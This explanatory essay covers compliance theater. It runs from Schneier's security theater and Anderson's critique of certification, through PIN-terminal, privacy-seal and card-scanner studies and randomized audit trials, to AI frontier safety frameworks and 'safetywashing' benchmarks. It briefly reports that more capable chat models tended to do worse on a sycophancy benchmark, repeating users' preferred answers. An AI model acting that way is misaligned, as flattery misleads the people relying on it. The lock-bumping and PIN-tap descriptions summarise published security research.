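# Compliance theater and box-ticking: when meeting requirements replaces reducing risk

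## Where the critique comes from and how compliance can fail

Compliance theater, informally called box-ticking, means meeting a requirement in a way that shows compliance but does little to reduce the risk the requirement is meant to address. People who cannot inspect a product or an organization themselves rely on visible signs of compliance, such as a certificate on a product, a completed checklist, or a policy on a company's website. Critics argue that these signs often remain in place where the protection behind them is weak or missing.

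The critique took its modern form in computer security, chiefly in the work of Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist who wrote about measures that comfort the public, and Ross Anderson, who taught security engineering at Cambridge. Anderson wrote about certification, in which an assessor states that a product or organization meets a standard. He traced its failures to who pays the assessor and who bears the loss when a product fails. Critics have since applied the argument to the safety documents of AI companies. Whether a given certificate goes with lower risk is an empirical question, and both men's work gives some guidance on when to expect that it doesn't.

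### Security theater

Schneier coined the term "security theater" in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*, where he wrote that some countermeasures "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality" (quoted in Popik, *Security Theater*). In *Beyond Security Theater* (2009), he gave the example of photo ID checks in office buildings. A uniformed guard checking cards looks like security, but nobody had explained how confirming that a visitor has an ID would stop an attack. He added that such measures use up resources needed elsewhere. In his view, the best defenses against terrorism are investigation, intelligence and emergency response, but most of that work is invisible, so it does little to help politicians win elections.

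Between these two texts, Schneier conceded that security theater is sometimes worthwhile. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes the radio tags that a hospital fastened to newborns' ankles to set off an alarm if a baby was taken out of the maternity ward. About 233 infant abductions had occurred in the United States in 22 years, against some 4 million births a year, which put the risk at about 1 in 375,000 per baby, while infant mortality was 1 in 145. Schneier concluded that the tags mainly calmed parents whose fear exceeded the danger, and that a cheap measure is worth having if it brings fear closer to the actual risk. Where people already feel safe enough, the same measure makes them overconfident, which he thought was the more common result. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* (Glaskowsky, 2008) reports a related objection from the audience at one of Schneier's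 talks, that people stay reassured and underestimate the danger if the threat later grows.

In *Why Vaccine Cards Are So Easily Forged*, Schneier (2022) admitted that he could fake a COVID vaccination card with a home printer, but he defended the cards because public health needs most people to follow the rules and can tolerate a few cheats. He called the card checks theater, though by his own definition the label hardly fits if they helped to contain the disease. How easily someone can cheat a check is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to its value. It matters much more when one attacker is enough to cause the harm than when the harm depends on how most people behave.

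### How certification fails

*Certification and Evaluation* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2009) examines whether the owners of industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations and factories, should adopt the computer security industry's certification schemes. Certification exists because sellers know more about their products than buyers do. Buyers will not pay extra for quality they cannot see, so good products tend to leave the market. A trustworthy certificate would fix this. The main scheme for computer security was the Common Criteria, an international framework under which commercial laboratories, licensed by governments, examine a product against a "protection profile" that lists the threats to assume and the protection to provide.

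How well a test measures security depends largely on who writes it. To "bump" a lock, an intruder inserts a cut-down key, applies a turning force and taps the key with a soft hammer, so that the pins jump to the line at which the cylinder can turn. Most high-security locks on the market were easy to open by this and similar techniques. The American standards for such locks required them to resist picking for a set time but did not mention bumping, so an honest and careful laboratory could still pass a lock that was easy to bump. Anderson and Fuloria observed that vendors had in effect written the standards and had chosen threats they could deal with fairly easily.

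The two authors also distinguished assurance, an estimate of how likely a system is to fail in a particular way, from evidence about process. They argued that too many security certifications show that the developers followed some method and ticked the right boxes, which is weak evidence about the likelihood of failure.

A certificate can also be accurate about one part of a product and leave out the part that matters. The IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant module in which banks kept cryptographic keys, was the first device to reach the highest level of FIPS-140, a US government standard for such equipment. Sensor mesh, resin, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors protected it from intruders. The evaluation did not cover the banking software loaded on the module, and *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes an attack on that software. The software released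 a strong 112-bit key only after encrypting it under another 112-bit key, but it also handled weak 56-bit keys for compatibility with older equipment. An attacker could have the module make two weak keys and find their values by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001. Because the software did not bind the halves of a key together, the attacker could then join the two weak keys into one 112-bit key and have the module encrypt its other keys under it. The attacker knew the value of the joined key, and so could decrypt every key in the module without defeating its physical protections. According to Anderson and Fuloria, most of IBM's customers had not known that the certificate excluded the software.

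Compliance can also fail when vendors choose their own assessors. Under the Orange Book, an earlier American scheme, government engineers examined products that the government itself meant to rely on. An evaluation often took two or three years, and approved products lagged well behind the commercial market. The European scheme that followed, and later the Common Criteria, let the vendor choose and pay a commercial laboratory. In 2001, Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* called this the "critical perverse incentive", because a vendor will look for the most lenient laboratory. In principle, national authorities could punish leniency by withdrawing a laboratory's license. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no case in which one had, and three years later Murdoch and colleagues still knew of none, though they had heard stricter laboratories complain of losing business. Researchers had broken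 several products that laboratories had passed, so the lack of revocations does not show that every laboratory did good work.

Anderson and Fuloria explain the authorities' reluctance by citing a dispute in the late 1990s over digital tachographs. The British and German governments objected that the French proposals were insecure. The French then wrote a protection profile to suit their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government accepted the French design, even though it would make roads somewhat less safe, rather than challenge the evaluation and undermine confidence in its own laboratories.

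Certificates also help to shift liability onto people who cannot check them. When customers disputed payments, British banks cited the security of their card system and argued that anyone who used the correct PIN must have got it from a negligent or complicit customer. Anderson had looked at older fraud at cash machines and found that American banks suffered much less of it than banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, even though the American banks spent less on security. American banks had to prove that a complaining customer was wrong, whereas in the other three countries the burden fell on the customer. Other differences between the four countries could explain the gap, but it fits his general rule that a party guards a system badly when someone else pays for the failures. He argued that a certificate can make the imbalance worse, because a court that sees one may be less willing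 to order the vendor to give technical documents to the customer's experts.

Anderson and Fuloria were more hopeful about control systems. The owner of a power station bears the losses from sabotage, understands the equipment, and buys enough of it to make demands on vendors and certifiers, so Anderson and Fuloria advised regulators to leave certification to such owners. Their advice calls for a little caution because ABB, which makes industrial control equipment, funded Fuloria's research.

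### The PIN entry devices

Several of these failures occurred in one product, the terminal on which a shopper types a card's PIN. For *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) bought two models widely used in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, for under $20 each. Both had passed Visa's evaluation, which required a device to meet one of four conditions, but neither met any of them. The conditions were that defeating the device's tamper detection would cost more than $25,000, or that planting a PIN-stealing bug would cost more than $25,000, take more than ten hours, or trigger detection. (Anderson and Fuloria later attributed the $25,000 figure to the Common Criteria profile, but the original study takes it from Visa's manual.)

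The weak point was the line between the terminal and the card. British banks had saved perhaps a dollar a card by issuing cards that could not encrypt the PIN, so the PIN and the card's details crossed this line unencrypted. Anyone who recorded both could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash abroad. On the Ingenico, a rear compartment for optional expansion cards gave access to the circuit board, and a bent paperclip pushed through a hole reached the line without leaving an external mark. On the Dione, the researchers drilled a hole 0.8 millimeters wide and inserted a needle. With some practice, attaching the tap took minutes. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson estimated in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* that recording and analyzing transactions required a couple of hundred pounds' worth of equipment and some experience of digital design. They repeated the attack in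 a London shop for the BBC and captured a journalist's card details and PIN, with the consent of the shop and the journalist. Most of the devices' sensor meshes, switches and sealed components worked as intended, but these mainly protected the banks' secrets.

The Ingenico was also described as "Common Criteria Evaluated". When the researchers asked what this meant, GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that oversaw the scheme in the UK, replied that the device had been evaluated but never certified. Certification would have required a published report and supervision by a government body. GCHQ did not object to anyone using the word "evaluated". APACS, the banks' trade association, had approved the device on the basis of a secret report. It refused to name the laboratory that did the evaluation or the country that had licensed the laboratory, and said that any discipline was a matter for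 that country's authority. No authority could act, because none had overseen the work and outsiders could not find out which laboratory had done it.

APACS defended the terminals and kept them in service. It replied that tampering was harder than the researchers described, that criminals had simpler methods, and that known cases in Britain were minimal and soon detected. The point about scale was fair, since a demonstration in one shop cannot show how common a crime is, although the researchers knew of two prosecutions in which the defendants were accused of stealing eight-figure sums. But the certificate concerned how difficult the attack was, so the small number of known cases does not justify it.

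Drimer and colleagues also made a point in the laboratories' favor. They described, but had not built, a thin circuit that a criminal might slip into the card slot to bypass all the tamper protection, and they doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could resist it. If they were right, no laboratory could honestly have passed such a terminal, and the requirement itself was unrealistic.

### When a badge separates careful firms from careless ones

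Economists treat a certificate as a signal of quality. Suppose a badge brings any firm 10 in extra sales. A careful firm can earn it for 4, because it already does most of what the assessor looks for, while a careless firm would have to spend 15 to change how it operates. The careful firm gains 6 by getting the badge, and the careless firm stays away because it would lose 5, so buyers can conclude that a firm with the badge is careful. The signal works only if the badge costs careful firms less than 10 and careless firms more than 10.

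If the assessor checks less thoroughly, the careless firm can pass for 5. It then gains 5 from the badge, so it gets one, and the buyer can no longer tell the firms apart. Anderson and Fuloria's condition is that the signal must be cheaper for the good vendor than for the bad one. That condition still holds when the good vendor pays 4 and the bad one pays 5, so it is necessary but not sufficient. The badge's worth must also lie between the two costs.

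The lax badge becomes a warning sign, rather than merely uninformative, if careless firms also have more to gain from it. Suppose the careful firm already has a good reputation, so the badge would add only 3 to its sales. It will not pay 4 for that, but the careless firm will still pay 5 to gain 10, so every badge now belongs to a careless firm. This is adverse selection, in which a badly checked certificate tends to attract the firms that most need to look trustworthy. Anderson and Fuloria supported the argument with Benjamin Edelman's study of websites carrying the TRUSTe privacy seal. Buyers who noticed the pattern would stop rewarding the badge, so the arrangement lasts only while they cannot see it, or while someone who does not bear the losses, such as a purchasing department or a regulator, keeps demanding the badge.

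### Ritual, and three ways to fail

Sociologists who study organizations reached a similar critique. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) traced the spread of audits from finance into medicine, teaching and the environment since the early 1980s to political demands for accountability and control, and called them "rituals of verification". In *The audit society*, an article of "second thoughts" on the book, Power (2000) granted that many of the book's claims needed more empirical support. The sociologist Lauren Edelman, who was not involved in the TRUSTe study, examined how American employers responded to civil rights law. The statutes did not clearly define compliance, so employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Courts increasingly accepted these structures as evidence of fair treatment without closely examining whether they reduced discrimination.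 Scholars call this symbolic compliance. It does not require bad faith, since the people who run the procedures may believe in them.

Compliance can fail in different ways, which need different remedies. Sometimes the requirement is wrong, so a product meets the standard but the standard does not address the real threat. This happened with the bumped locks and with the IBM module, whose certified hardware was never the weak point. In other cases the certificate is false. The standard is sound but the certified party does not meet it, usually because the assessor did not look hard enough. Stricter assessors would fix false certificates but would not make the locks any safer. The PIN terminals had both problems, since they fell short of Visa and APACS requirements that were probably impossible to meet.

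Displacement is harder to see. The standard is sound and the organization meets it, but compliance takes effort or attention needed for other protection. For example, a hospital's computer staff might spend months assembling evidence for an audit and put off a security update. Stricter assessment can make displacement worse. Schneier claimed that counterterrorism spending displaced other protection, but did not measure the effect. Measuring it is difficult because one has to know what the organization would otherwise have done with the time.

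### The AI documents

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this tradition to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*, drawing on Power and on the study of industrial disasters. They list symbolic compliance among the hazards of an organization's culture and describe model-focused auditing and documentation as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". "Unvalidated" means that nobody has shown that these practices lead to safer outcomes, which is a weaker claim than saying they are useless. They also argue that safety is a property of the whole system of people, incentives and machines, so evidence about a model alone cannot establish it.

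Four kinds of document attract most of this criticism. A model card is a short description, published with a model, of its intended uses, test results and known limitations. A system card is usually longer and also covers the safeguards around the model and its pre-release safety tests. In a risk report, the developer judges how dangerous its models are and explains why it considers its precautions adequate. A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of the most capable models states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Outside testers sometimes contribute, but the developer normally writes all four documents and decides what to publish. Most of them are therefore not checked even by a vendor-paid laboratory of the kind Anderson distrusted.

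## What tests of certificates, audits and inspections have found

Researchers have compared certificates and audit reports for websites, card payments and factories with evidence that the assessor did not control. Most of these studies tested whether the certificate was accurate. Two randomized trials measured whether checking reduced harm.

### Who bought a lax seal

In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which charged them for certification. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared TRUSTe's member list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites. The software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and look for spyware. Among popular sites, 50 of the 924 with a TRUSTe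 seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 without one (2.5%).

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites carry it more often than untrustworthy ones. By Edelman's counts, about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy ones. A shopper who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal. The seal was only a weak warning, though, because nearly 95% of certified sites counted as trustworthy.

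TRUSTe's members still looked worse when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms. This comparison tested whether they looked worse simply because they ran complicated sites, which can fail automated tests in more ways. The association was weaker but still statistically significant, and it also held after adjustment for a site's popularity and type.

A more serious objection is that SiteAdvisor did not test TRUSTe's own rules. TRUSTe mainly required sites to disclose how they used personal data and to accept complaints. By Edelman's reading it set no limit on how many emails a site sent or on advertising software bundled with downloads. One certified site, Maxmoolah, sent a test address 485 emails a week. Edelman answered that users take a seal as a general sign of good conduct, which is plausible, but it means that many of the bad sites may have met the standard.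 In that case the requirement was wrong. (Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.)

TRUSTe also showed signs of poor checking. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet after complaints and cleared the company. A lawsuit by New York's attorney general later revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its own privacy policy. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

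BBBOnLine, a rival seal, had stricter requirements. It was run by the Better Business Bureau, a network of American consumer-complaint organizations, and applicants had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample, about 1%, were untrustworthy. That looks much better than TRUSTe's record, but with so few failures the advantage over uncertified sites was not statistically significant. Edelman wrote that the advantage also held among complex sites, but his table shows an estimate with the opposite sign for that group, which was also not significant. BBBOnLine's checks were slow and applications piled up. It had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman collected his data, and it later closed the program to new applicants. A strict seal may well identify better firms, but too few firms had this one for it to be much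 use to shoppers.

### Certificates for shops with serious flaws

Edelman had to use a stand-in for what TRUSTe promised. Payment card security can be tested more directly, because card companies publish a detailed standard, PCI DSS, that every shop taking cards must meet. Large merchants need an on-site audit, but most online shops only fill in a questionnaire about themselves and pass a quarterly scan, in which a commercial service probes the website from outside.

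For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019), the researchers built a working online shop, planted 35 flaws in it, and ordered scans as ordinary customers would. A scanner could detect 29 of the flaws from outside, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those before it could be certified. After each scan, they fixed only what the scanning service required, then ordered another, until the shop passed. They did not name the services because some vendors forbid customers to publish test results.

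| Service | Price | Approved by the card industry's council | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left when it certified the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

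All six services certified the shop while it still had major flaws. Even the best one certified it with seven flaws that the rules required the shop to fix. Price did not reliably indicate quality, since Scanner 4 ran on Scanner 1's infrastructure and gave the same results but cost a sixth as much.

Some flaws are hard to find from outside. None of the services detected the planted SQL injection flaws, which let an intruder type database commands into a login form, although each tried, sending between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests according to the shop's logs. (According to the paper's introduction, no approved scanner detected cross-site request forgery, in which another website sends commands in a logged-in customer's name, but in the results table Scanner 2 did.) Services also waived flaws they had found, which the difficulty of detection does not explain. All six noticed that the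 shop's database was reachable from the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but four certified the shop anyway. Anderson predicted such leniency where the customer chooses the assessor, although the experiment did not test the vendors' motives.

The researchers then ran 17 unobtrusive checks on 1,203 real shops and found at least one disqualifying flaw in 1,031 of them (86%). The most common, found in 63% of the shops, was loading scripts from other websites without verifying that nobody had altered them, which an attacker can exploit only with some preparation. More serious flaws were far less common. Sensitive information was sent unencrypted by 14% of the shops, and 5% exposed their database to the internet, but the researchers found no database with a default password. They assumed that most of the shops had passed a scan, because banks require one, but did not see the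 certificates. Some shops may have skipped the scan or changed their sites afterwards.

Rahaman and colleagues could not test on-site audits, so their results don't cover the checks that the largest merchants undergo. For smaller shops, though, the scan is the main outside check, and a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the most comprehensive questionnaire. The industry's council passed the findings to the companies that run its own tests of scanners, and told the researchers that it routinely warns or removes scanning services after complaints from customers. If so, it is more willing to discipline assessors than the Common Criteria authorities were.

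The scanner experiment is good evidence of false certificates because the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with the shop. The accusations against Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, are much harder to assess. Delve helps companies get SOC 2 reports, in which a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls after examining them. Large customers often demand one before they buy.

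In March 2026, an anonymous writer called Deepdelver alleged in *Delve - Fake Compliance as a Service* (2026) that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, had cooperative audit firms sign them, and produced identical reports for all its clients. The writer, who worked for one of those clients, also described ready-made minutes for board meetings that never took place and a public security page that was complete before the company had done any of the work. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Deepdelver compared leaked reports and claimed that they all described the effectiveness of a particular security procedure in the same words.

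Delve denied all this in *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, that the minutes and policies are templates for customers to edit, and that overlap between reports is normal when companies adopt the same set of controls. Its chief executive, Kaushik, was more apologetic later, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and offering free re-audits to all active customers. He also said that the accuser had bought Delve's product under false pretenses, stolen internal data and taken it out of context.

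These are the parties' own accounts, not findings by a court or regulator. Delve's point about templates would explain why reports describe the same controls in the same words. It explains less well why they give identical accounts of how well the controls worked, because an auditor has to test the controls at each company. However, auditors may also use stock phrases for clean results. The offer of re-audits does not amount to an admission of fabrication, and a document may be genuine even if it was stolen. If the allegations are true, the reports were false certificates. The companies that relied on them may then bear the liability, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

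Deepdelver wrote that their own employer adopted Delve's standard policies knowing that they were inaccurate, because it did not have time to rewrite them. The company wanted the report to close sales. Customers who want only the document put little pressure on an assessor to check more carefully.

### Problems that remain after perfect compliance

Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, examined the standards themselves rather than the assessors. They looked for what could still go wrong if an organization followed a standard to the letter. Six researchers went line by line through the American tax authority's rules for protecting tax records, and smaller groups of them did the same for the payment-card standard and one of the security standards for the North American power grid. They recorded 148 problems: 81 in the tax rules, 46 in the card standard and 21 in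 the grid standard.

Some were omissions. The tax rules described how technicians should restore a system from a backup after an attack but did not require them to check the backup first, so they could reinstall the intruder's software. Other rules made security worse. The tax rules required users to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down. The card standard imposed extra audit checks only on organizations that had automated monitoring of their wireless networks, so a company could avoid the risk of failing those checks by not installing the monitoring.

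The team asked four compliance experts to assess 49 of the problems. The experts confirmed 36, judged 10 plausible and rejected 3. Nearly all the confirmations concerned the tax and card standards. For the grid standard, the expert confirmed only one of nine problems and called seven plausible, partly because companion standards that the team had not considered cover some of the gaps. The 49 included a disproportionate number of the problems that the team considered most serious, so the confirmation rate can't be assumed to apply to all 148. Confirming a weakness also doesn't show that anyone exploited it. The study does not compare breach rates, so it cannot show whether organizations that comply are safer than those that don't.

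NIST, the American standards agency, can reasonably argue that nobody meant these programs to serve as audit checklists. Many of the omissions would do little harm if competent staff read the documents as guidance. The experts rejected two of the problems in the tax rules because New York City's security office already took the missing precautions as standard practice. But all four experts had seen auditors go through the documents line by line, and the grid expert had audited sites that did only what the standard required. Standards can also improve, and the card industry had already corrected one of the problems in the next version of its standard. The tax authority did not reply to nine attempts to contact it.

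These are mostly wrong requirements, but the study also has some of the few available figures on displacement. New York's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for a tax-records audit, and power companies often prepare for a year. Some of that time goes into fixing real weaknesses, and Stevens and colleagues did not measure what the staff would otherwise have done. The grid expert described a more direct harm, which is that power companies can be fined for weaknesses they find and report themselves, and this discourages them from looking. Many also avoid installing separate equipment to store security logs, partly because each new device could lead to a fine.

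### Randomized trials

None of this evidence shows what would have happened without the certificate or the audit. Even a flawed, carelessly enforced standard might prevent some harm. Randomized trials can test whether it does, because researchers assign the stricter check at random and then measure the harm itself.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such a trial, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so the auditor had the same reason to be lenient as a Common Criteria laboratory. In about half of the trial's 473 factories, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff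 revisited a random sample of these factories to repeat the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements put the figure at about 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Anderson's explanation of false certificates fits this misreporting well. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

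The pollution limits were the same for both groups, so the trial isolates the effect of changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked. The researchers introduced those changes together, so the trial doesn't show which mattered most. Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory or cut off its utilities. If it had no power to punish, honest reports might not have reduced pollution.

California's workplace safety agency picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Relative to the uninspected workplaces, injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no detectable effect on jobs, sales or business survival. Serious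 injuries fell too, which suggests that the decline was not just a result of employers discouraging workers from reporting injuries after an inspection, since that would mainly hide minor ones.

These two trials are strong evidence that compliance is not always theater. In Gujarat, the critics were right about the existing audits, but the same requirement reduced pollution once the auditors no longer depended on the factories. In California, inspections may well have diverted some managers from other safety work, but the total number of injuries of every kind, including any caused by that neglect, still fell. Neither trial tested a certificate that a company buys to reassure its customers, and in both a regulator could penalize those who failed. Pollution and injuries are also much easier to count than the security failures that a certificate is supposed to prevent.

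## What AI safety documents and benchmarks can show

The trials in Gujarat and California measured pollution and injuries. The evidence about AI safety documents is mostly less direct. Researchers have read what companies wrote, asked developers what they think of the paperwork, and compared models' scores on safety tests.

### Scoring the frameworks

After an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who makes decisions, who checks them and who can object. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0% if the framework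 did not mention it to 100% if the framework fully met it. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". At least two other researchers reviewed each score.

| Company | Overall score | Risk governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
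| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |

Seven companies scored zero for internal audit and eight for having an executive in charge of risk. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. (The scores predate the new version of its framework that Anthropic released in February 2026.)

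The criteria describe an ideal, so low scores were to be expected. A company that copied the best provision from each of its peers would have scored 54% overall, 75% on governance and only 39% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies have not adopted good governance practices that banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago, while nobody may yet know how to estimate the risks of frontier AI well. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI, where all six worked, had helped G42 write the framework that came third.

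A score like this measures what a company has written. The company could raise it by adding a paragraph about internal audit before any auditor had started work. Rewording can also lower it. Google DeepMind once promised in its framework that it "will" update its safety arguments, but a later version said that it "may" do so if necessary. Its score for monitoring safeguards fell, regardless of what its staff were doing in practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that they checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good. A company could get credit for a danger threshold set too high to catch anything. Anthropic scored 75% for external review, although its framework limited the reviewers to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anderson and Fuloria considered this kind of evidence about process weak.

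Rankings also depend on what assessors measure. Meta was slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers factors such as published safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The AI Safety Index, another broad scorecard, also put Google DeepMind ahead.

The scores are most useful as evidence about accountability, and much weaker evidence about which company's models are the most dangerous. Outsiders cannot show that a company broke a promise if the promise was too vague, and most of these frameworks left the important decisions to the company.

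### What the paperwork does inside a company

In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) asked developers at a start-up what they thought of such requirements. The start-up, which makes AI tools for industrial training, had about ten people in development and related roles. In November 2025, eight of its staff spent 90 minutes discussing 14 requirements from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, until they agreed where to place each one on a chart of effort against impact.

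Technical documentation and formal risk management were both rated high effort and low impact. The developers called the benefits of technical documentation beyond compliance "negligible". They already looked for risks when they debugged and reviewed code, and saw the formal process as something for auditors. They were much keener on the requirement to log what the system does, because they already wanted those records to trace errors that customers reported.

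Seven of the eight also agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for time and resources. This suggests that compliance may displace other work, but it is an opinion, and product quality is not the same as safety.

Eight people at one company are a small sample, and none of its products counted as high-risk under the law. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer, but any politeness toward him should have raised his colleagues' ratings of the paperwork, so it does not explain the low ones. A more important limit is that the staff judged the paperwork's impact from a developer's point of view. Much of this documentation is meant for outsiders who cannot see the code, and Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept that outside oversight needs such evidence. The workshop shows how box-ticking can start, but it did not test whether the documents reduce harm.

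*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) distinguishes the governance value of paperwork from its effect on risk, and applies the distinction to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Paperwork has governance value if it helps an organization notice a problem, decide what to do about it or correct it. It reduces risk only if it leads to a change that makes harm less likely or less severe.

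The study was a simulation in which GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, played four roles at a lender, from a senior executive to the person who looks after an AI system. In each role it used the NIST framework to deal with problems such as signs that the lender was treating a protected group differently. A language model graded the 120 answers. All of them turned the framework into sensible tasks for the role, but only 57 showed governance value, and only 22 of those also described a plausible way to reduce risk.

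All 30 answers from the senior executive had governance value, compared with 3 of 30 from the person looking after the system. The grading rules made some of this gap inevitable, because an answer had to connect the problem to someone with the authority to act, and executives have that authority. Risk reduction was plausible in 17 of 60 answers about a conventional model that scores loan applicants, but in only 5 of 60 about a chatbot-like assistant for loan officers. Staff could adjust a threshold in the scoring model, whereas the assistant's risks came from how much people relied on it, which is harder to monitor and correct. No real organization took part, so the counts don't measure how often the framework works in practice.

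In reply to the charge of box-ticking, Kroll and colleagues argue that documents can be crucial when teams use them to find and settle problems, from the first design choices to the review after an accident, but do little when someone fills them in after the work is done. Their best example of a record that affects decisions comes from the engineers who keep large websites running. Managers agree in advance how much a service may fail, which the engineers call an error budget. If the service exceeds it, new features can be delayed. Managers can often overrule the delay, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review.

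This arrangement works partly because reliable websites are also good for business. Kroll and colleagues think that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulators. They base this on argument and on examples from other industries.

The practical test of a frontier safety framework is whether a bad result can delay a release and who can overrule the delay. The frameworks score better on this than on most other criteria. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, although senior executives usually have the final say.

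### Capability progress presented as safety progress

Developers can use test results as well as documents for safety-washing. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for scoring AI models. If larger and better-trained models automatically score higher on a "safety" benchmark, a developer can present ordinary technical progress as safety progress.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how far this was possible. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and proceeded in three steps:

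1. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that each benchmark counted on the same scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that differed most from model to model. If *B<sub>ij</sub>* is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j* and *w<sub>j</sub>* is that benchmark's weight, the model's capability score is the sum of *w<sub>j</sub>B<sub>ij</sub>* over all 12 benchmarks. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table.
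3. They ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, around zero if they are unrelated, and negative if the more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

Ren and colleagues found that capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and they called any correlation below 40% low. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions, was a common test of alignment, meaning how well a model does what its operators want. Its correlation with capability was 78.7%, so it measured capability about as much as the capability benchmarks did. Its correlation with the amount of computing power used in training was 79.8%. Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a lower correlation with capability, 62.1%. On a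 benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, more capable models tended to do worse. Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot reliably guess which benchmarks track capability and should measure the correlation.

Those figures come from 2024 models, such as Llama-3 70B, which much stronger models have since replaced. Later studies suggest that a safety benchmark's correlation with general capability also depends on how the benchmark is scored. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if a record of an agent's actions is safe or unsafe. When they gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores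 on a general knowledge test. When they counted only how often a model recognized safe records as safe, the correlation was 0.16.

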